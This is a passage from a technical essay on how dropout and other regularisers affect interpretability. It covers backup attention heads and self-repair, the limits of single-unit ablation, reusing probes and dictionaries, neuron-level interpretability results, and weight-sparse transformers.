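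Removing either unit alone has no effect, but removing both eliminates the output. A researcher who removed one unit at a time would therefore give each a score of zero, even though the output depends entirely on beds. In a plain network with only unit A, that unit would score 1. Comparing the two networks would then make it look as if dropout had stopped the network relying on beds, when it had only added a copy of unit A.

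The remedy is to ablate units in sets, and to compare the damage with that from random sets of the same size. Since 100 units already have 4,950 pairs and about 10³⁰ subsets, researchers need a way to choose the sets:

- Random sets. If each unit has an even chance of removal, A and B disappear together in a quarter of the sets. Five copies of a feature would all disappear in only one set in 32.
- Greedy search, which repeatedly removes whichever unit does the most further damage. Zhou and colleagues lowered accuracy on a class by about 28 points with five units chosen this way, and by more than 40 with ten, while random sets did almost nothing. But greedy search can miss A and B, because removing either one first has no effect.
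- Groups of units with correlated activity. This finds A and B, which always switch on together, but misses a backup unit that stays silent until another unit fails. To find backups, one has to remove the known units and search again.

A cue-conflict test avoids the problem because taking the bed out of the image switches off every copy of the feature at once. If removing the bed changes the output but removing single units doesn't, redundancy is a likely reason.

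### Backup heads in language models

Wang and colleagues came across backups while studying how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the right next word is "Mary". The model has 12 attention layers, each with 12 heads that work in parallel. Three of these heads, called name movers, copy "Mary" to the output. On average, the model scored the right name 3.56 points above the wrong one.

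Removing all three name movers reduced this gap by only 5%. Wang and colleagues repeated their search on the damaged model and found other heads doing the copying, eight of which they called backup name movers. They suggested that dropout in training had made the model robust to failing parts.

Their full explanation of the task used 26 heads. It held up when they removed random sets or whole groups of heads. But a greedy search found sets whose removal affected the 26 heads and the complete model differently, by up to 87% of the original gap.

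*Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the repair to two heads that are not spare copies. These heads normally lower the score of the right name, and they lower it less once the name movers are removed.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, then found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter language model trained without any dropout. On 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport an athlete plays, they replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the network, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the score that the predicted word would otherwise have lost. Some of this came from a later attention layer that contributed more, and some from MLP layers that suppressed the predicted word less.

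Self-repair in a model trained without dropout shows that self-repair doesn't require dropout. McGrath and colleagues write that this disproves the dropout explanation, but dropout could still have contributed to self-repair in GPT-2 small. The two models differ in size, data and much else, and an effect that occurs without dropout could still be stronger with it. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training may occasionally break parts of a network by accident, which would reward robustness in the same way as dropout.

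Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair across several model families and sizes when they removed single heads on ordinary training text. The repair was incomplete, varied a lot between prompts, and sometimes overshot the original effect. One cause was LayerNorm, which rescales the activation vector to a standard size and so can produce self-repair without a backup head or dropout. For example, a vector with two perpendicular parts of length 3 and 4 has a total length of 5, and dividing by 5 leaves the second part at 0.8. Without the first part, the total length is 4, so the second part becomes 1.

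It is also unclear whether ordinary dropout does the right kind of damage to produce backup heads. If it zeroes attention weights at r = 0.1, a given name mover loses its link to "Mary" in one example in ten, but all three lose it together in only one in a thousand. Training would therefore reward compensating for the loss of a single head much more often than for the loss of all three.

A controlled test would train the same small transformer from scratch on the same text with no dropout, with ordinary dropout at two rates, and with dropout of whole heads. It would need at least five seeds per condition and compare the networks at equal loss with dropout off. Heads in different networks don't correspond, so the researcher should choose which to remove by function, for instance the three that add most to the right name's score. The researcher would then measure what share of the lost score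 later layers restore, holding the LayerNorm scaling fixed and counting backup heads separately from heads that merely suppress less. If dropout causes backup heads, their share should rise with the dropout rate, and most steeply when training drops whole heads. If their share is about the same without dropout, the cause lies elsewhere in training or in the architecture.

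## Inspecting a model in light of how it was regularised

GPT-2 small was trained with dropout, while the 7-billion-parameter model in *The Hydra Effect* was trained without it. When researchers apply a finding from older language models to newer ones, the models may therefore differ in regularisation as well as size.

### Where dropout is still in use

In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) report that BERT, GPT-2 and T5 all used dropout at a rate of 0.1, while no dropout is reported for LLaMA, Meta's 2023 family of open models. They describe omitting dropout as the recent trend for large models.

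A network overfits mostly when it sees the same examples repeatedly, and training the largest language models usually exhausts the computing budget before the data. *No Train No Gain* (2023) describes training in a single pass as typical for such models, and notes that dropout is known to help when data repeat. *One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019) had already proposed using no dropout in the first pass and more as the number of passes grows.

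By the same reasoning, dropout still makes sense for small data sets, for fine-tuning and for many image classifiers. Prince and colleagues trained their AlexNets for 100 passes through ImageNet. Liu and colleagues themselves used dropout rates of 0.1 and 0.15 when they fine-tuned their models for two or three passes. A current language model may therefore have had dropout only in fine-tuning, and it may have had weight decay throughout. All the pretraining runs in the 2025 study used AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay built in, so the study didn't test pretraining without weight decay.

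Much interpretability research studies models trained with dropout. The backup name movers, the autoencoders that Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 times, and GPT-4's explanations of 307,000 neurons all concern GPT-2. The test in which CKA failed to detect the deletion of most of a layer's directions used BERT. But these models had only light dropout. The factor r/(1 − r) in the dropout penalty is 0.11 for GPT-2 (r = 0.1) and 1 for the classic MNIST experiments (r = 0.5), so dropout put about a ninth as much pressure on GPT-2. GPT-2 may therefore not show the effects found in those experiments.

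### What changed when dropout was left out

Liu and colleagues trained BERT on 10 billion tokens of web text, and two Pythia models (160 million and 1.4 billion parameters) on a large mixed collection. They compared no dropout with rates of up to 0.3, and also tried "early dropout", which stops after the first 35% of training. The models without dropout had lower loss on held-out text. The Pythia models without it were better at distinguishing grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. BERT without it answered questions better after fine-tuning, but was only marginally better at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Early dropout also did worse than no dropout.

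Some of this could be due to slower learning. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the gap grew with the dropout rate, and training with dropout was slower and less stable. A short run would exaggerate the harm from anything that slows learning, but the length of training is unclear. The paper reports 1.5 million steps and about 1.1 billion tokens, but that many steps at its stated batch sizes would use about 98 billion tokens for the smaller Pythia model and 12 billion for the larger one.

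All of those tests measure behaviour. The evidence about the inside of the models comes from editing facts in BERT. Liu and colleagues took facts with several phrasings each, swapped the answers within each type of fact, and taught the model the false versions. They then tested it on phrasings that they had held back. They used two editing methods:

- MEND trains a small helper network that turns the usual fine-tuning gradient into a change to the MLP weights, while trying to leave other facts alone.
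- ReFT leaves the weights as they are and learns a correction to the hidden vectors, confined to a few directions.

With enough pretraining, MEND succeeded more often on the model without dropout, and the difference was statistically clear. ReFT worked equally well on both models. Liu and colleagues suggest that dropout leads the model to store several independent copies of a fact, so an edit has to change every copy.

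That would be a real change in redundancy, but they did not count copies. The model without dropout was also the better language model, and a better model may be easier to edit. The ReFT result fits the copying explanation if the copies sit on different neurons of the same layer, because their outputs add up to one direction and ReFT corrects the sum. It fits less well if the copies are in different layers. Removing larger and larger sets of neurons from two models matched on loss would test the explanation more directly.

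If the mask acts on an MLP layer's hidden neurons, four copies of a neuron would reduce the noise as described earlier. Copying would gain nothing if the mask acts on the layer's output vector, because the copies have already been added together by then. The paper says only that dropout was applied to "attention and MLP blocks".

### What to record about training

An inspector should therefore record more than "dropout 0.1". The record should include the rate (converted to r), exactly where the mask acts, and whether dropout stayed on throughout training. The schedule matters because a regulariser's effects can last after it is switched off. Bricken and colleagues found that adding noise early in training left activity sparser long after they had stopped adding it. The record should also include the number of passes over the data, the weight decay, the type of normalisation, and the same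 details for any fine-tuning.

The optimiser may also align features with individual coordinates. The usual argument is that a transformer's residual stream, the vector passed from layer to layer, should have no preferred axes because no activation function acts on its coordinates separately. Yet trained models seem to have some. A 2023 note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of interpretability reports from Anthropic, provisionally attributes them to the Adam optimiser, which scales the update for each coordinate separately. Someone who found aligned features in the residual stream of a model trained with dropout could easily mistake the optimiser's effect for an effect of dropout.

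A model's dropout rate is hard to determine after training if it wasn't recorded. A model report may not mention dropout even if it was used, and a configuration file may show the rate for fine-tuning but not for pretraining. The rate also can't be reliably inferred from the trained network, since robustness to lost units and low-dimensional activity both have other causes. In such cases, it is sensible to mark the rate as unknown and avoid explanations that depend on it.

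Running the same input through the model twice before taking any measurements is a useful check that dropout is off. If the activations differ by more than rounding error, dropout is probably still on. It is easy to leave on by mistake. The question-answering appendix of the 2025 study lists a dropout rate of 0.1 for "training and evaluation", which may be a wording error or may mean that dropout stayed on during evaluation.

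### When to expect features on single neurons

Dropout is a poor guide to whether a model's individual neurons will be interpretable. Dreyer and colleagues found clearer neurons with dropout in VGG networks but almost no change in ResNets, and Zhou and colleagues found far fewer interpretable units when dropout acted on the layer itself. The type of layer is a better guide, because the activation function encourages features to line up with an MLP's hidden neurons but not with the coordinates of the residual stream.

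Late in 2026, several groups reported that MLP neurons in current models are easier to interpret than most researchers had thought. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata counts each sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative, as a separate "pole". In Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

Dropout may not explain why this figure is higher than Cammarata's figure for GPT-2 XL, which is about 70% according to the Hindustan Times. GPT-2 was trained with dropout and most recent models aren't, but the two models also differ in size, data and architecture, and the percentages measure different things. If 90% of poles have one job and the two poles of a neuron are independent, only 81% of neurons have one job on each side, which would account for nearly half of the gap.

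The essay's more useful comparison concerns InceptionV1, an early image classifier in which almost none of the last-layer neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained it with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and found that 99–100% of these neurons were interpretable. Neurons in smaller versions covered broader concepts rather than combining unrelated ones. For example, a smaller network had one neuron for all cars where a larger one had several for different kinds. If this holds up, architecture can determine whether neurons are easy to interpret. But not every change that helps training will have this effect, since Bau and colleagues found far fewer concept detectors after adding batch normalisation to AlexNet.

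*I Can See Everything*, by thezvi, quotes Cammarata's list of reasons why a neuron may seem to have several meanings: bad tools, bad explanations, bad learning, generalisation that branches into related concepts, and superposition. Regularisation isn't on the list, although "bad learning" is broad enough to include it.

In Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) start from a neuron's effect on the output. They note that a neuron can respond to unrelated inputs and still have one effect. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct looks polysemantic because it responds to both John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it adds the name "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Their tests switch off neurons in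 trained models or move the neurons' outputs to other layers. These tests can show how a model uses its neurons but can't separate the effect of dropout from that of anything else in training.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model with 35 billion parameters. For each token, they silenced the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's expert layers, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single or clearly dominant role, though some were polysemantic. Sparse activity is expected if features align with neurons, because rotating a sparse code makes more neurons active, but it doesn't prove that they align.

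It also doesn't make the whole model simple. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit of a 2.9% rise in loss to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token rose about twentyfold. Particular behaviours can need far fewer neurons. Arora and colleagues found that about 100 were enough to control whether a verb agrees with its subject.

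Someone inspecting a recent language model can reasonably start with MLP neurons, whatever the dropout rate. The first check is the rotation test of Bau and colleagues, which runs the same labelling procedure on the layer's original activations and on randomly rotated ones. If the explanations for random directions are as good as those for neurons, the neurons' good scores reflect the labelling tool or the data.

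### When removing one unit says too little

Copies are most likely when the layer itself had high dropout and plenty of spare neurons. But the absence of dropout doesn't make single ablations reliable. Self-repair occurs without it, and Shone and Dunlap found that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. The effect of removing one unit is best read as the part of its contribution that the rest of the network could not make up for.

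How misleading this is depends on what later layers do with the copies. Suppose four neurons each contribute ¼ to a score of 1, and the model answers correctly if the score is above ½.

| Neurons removed | Score if contributions add up | Answer | Score if any one neuron is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Right | 1 |
| 1 | 0.75 | Right | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | Undecided | 1 |
| 3 | 0.25 | Wrong | 1 |
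| 4 | 0 | Wrong | 0 |

When the contributions add up, removing each neuron separately lowers the score by 0.25, and the four effects sum correctly to 1. An inspector who measures only accuracy sees no effect from any of these removals. Much apparent redundancy could come from this choice of measure, and recording the score avoids it. When any one neuron is enough, as in the earlier example of the two bed units, recording the score doesn't help either.

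A quick way to check whether single ablations are adequate for a behaviour is to take the ten units that contribute most to the output, remove each alone, and then remove all ten together. If the joint effect is close to the sum of the single effects, they probably are. If it is much larger, the units compensate for one another and the inspector needs to search over sets of units. A small joint effect is not yet evidence that the behaviour lies elsewhere, because backup units may contribute only after these ten are removed. The inspector should repeat the test on the damaged model to catch them.

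### Reusing a probe or a dictionary

A probe is a small classifier that predicts one property from a layer's activations. The success of a probe trained on one model when applied to another depends first on whether the two models share coordinates, and then on how each was regularised.

Models trained from different random weights don't represent features along the same directions in activation space, so a probe trained on one model should fail when applied directly to another, and its failure isn't evidence that dropout changed the features. One can fit a linear map from the second model's activations to the first's on a common set of inputs, then apply the probe to the mapped activations. The result needs to be compared with a baseline from two models that differ only in their seed. Training a new probe on the second model is often easier.

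Fine-tuned models are more promising. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared individual neurons in fine-tuned models with the same neurons in the base models, and concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons acquired in pretraining. A change of regulariser is also most likely to go unnoticed in fine-tuned models, because fine-tuning may add dropout that pretraining did not use.

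The main risk then is a change of scale. Suppose a dictionary entry switches on when a feature's strength exceeds 0.5 and outputs the excess, so a strength of 0.8 gives 0.3. If the new regulariser halves the activations, the strength falls to 0.4 and the entry outputs zero, although the feature is still present in the same direction. A probe with a fixed threshold fails in the same way.

To check a probe, the inspector should first use a few hundred labelled examples from the new model to see whether positive examples still score above negative ones. If they do, the probe's direction still works and the threshold needs resetting. If not, retraining the probe on the new model shows whether the property can still be read along another direction. Shi and colleagues stress that even a successful probe supports only a weak claim, because the model may not use the property.

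The first check on a dictionary from the old model is to rescale the new model's activations to their old average size, then compare the dictionary's reconstruction error on them with that of a dictionary trained on the new model. Similar errors are necessary for reusing the old dictionary, but not sufficient. Shi and colleagues cite a study in which autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard tests. Entries that matter for the inspection should therefore also pass a causal test, in which changing the entry changes the output in a way consistent with its label. Dictionaries also vary between seeds, so a missing entry means little unless a second dictionary lacks it too.

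Reusing another model's dictionary may be unnecessary, since Neuronpedia, a public library of interpretability tools, lists dictionaries for recent open models including Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and Olmo 3. Inspecting neurons directly requires no separate training. In Shone and Dunlap's tests, selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

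### Regularising to make models easier to inspect

A developer could choose a regulariser that makes the model easier to inspect, instead of adapting the inspection to the model. Dropout is a weak candidate. It has no consistent effect on how readable neurons are, it encourages the network to copy features across units, which hides how important a unit is, and it lowers performance in single-pass pretraining.

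Adding noise to the inputs of MLP layers looks better for sparsity. In the small language model of Bricken and colleagues, a moderate amount of noise sharply reduced activity without lowering accuracy, but more noise lowered accuracy, and AlexNet performed badly with any noise. Nobody has shown that the remaining activity is easier to interpret. There is more direct evidence for an L1 penalty on activations, which made VGG neurons clearer and less redundant than dropout did. However, Lecomte and colleagues showed that such a penalty can also cause one neuron to represent unrelated features by accident.

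Rewarding readable neurons carries a further risk. The softmax linear unit, an alternative activation function described in the Transformer Circuits Thread, raised the share of MLP neurons with a quick, clear interpretation from 35% to 60% while preserving performance, but it may have made some other features harder to find. A developer who counts only the readable neurons would miss this, so the evaluation should also measure how much of the model's behaviour those neurons explain.

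*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists training for sparse features and training for sparse weights as separate approaches. Training for sparse weights limits connections rather than activity. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers in which most weights are exactly zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. They then pruned the models further to isolate the parts needed for simple tasks.

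A small calculation shows why this differs from the other methods. Take hidden units without ReLUs, uncorrelated inputs with a variance of 1, and outputs that must reproduce the inputs:

| Arrangement | Sum of squared weights | Dropout penalty at r = 0.5 | Nonzero weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature on one unit | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| One feature on four equal copies | 2 | 0.25 | 8 |
| Two features, one unit each | 4 | 2 | 4 |
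| Two features, rotated by 45 degrees | 4 | 2 | 8 |

Weight decay neither encourages nor discourages copying a feature across neurons or rotating features into mixtures. Dropout encourages copying, but has no effect on rotation when the features are equal and there are no ReLUs. A limit on the number of nonzero weights discourages both, because copies and mixtures use up connections that the network needs elsewhere. It therefore pushes the network towards one feature per neuron and few spare copies, which suits inspection by removing single units.

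Gao and colleagues found neurons that matched natural concepts, joined by a few understandable connections. Sparser weights made the models easier to understand but worse at predicting text. Larger models eased this trade-off, but it remained difficult to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, far fewer than a current language model has.

The late-2026 results on neurons weaken one argument for accepting that trade-off. If most neurons in ordinary models already have one main function, a developer gains less by forcing features onto single neurons. But inneratom-ai's count suggests that larger models use more neurons for each token, and an inspector who knows what each neuron does must still work out how thousands of them combine. Sparse connections address that problem directly, unlike dropout or weight decay.
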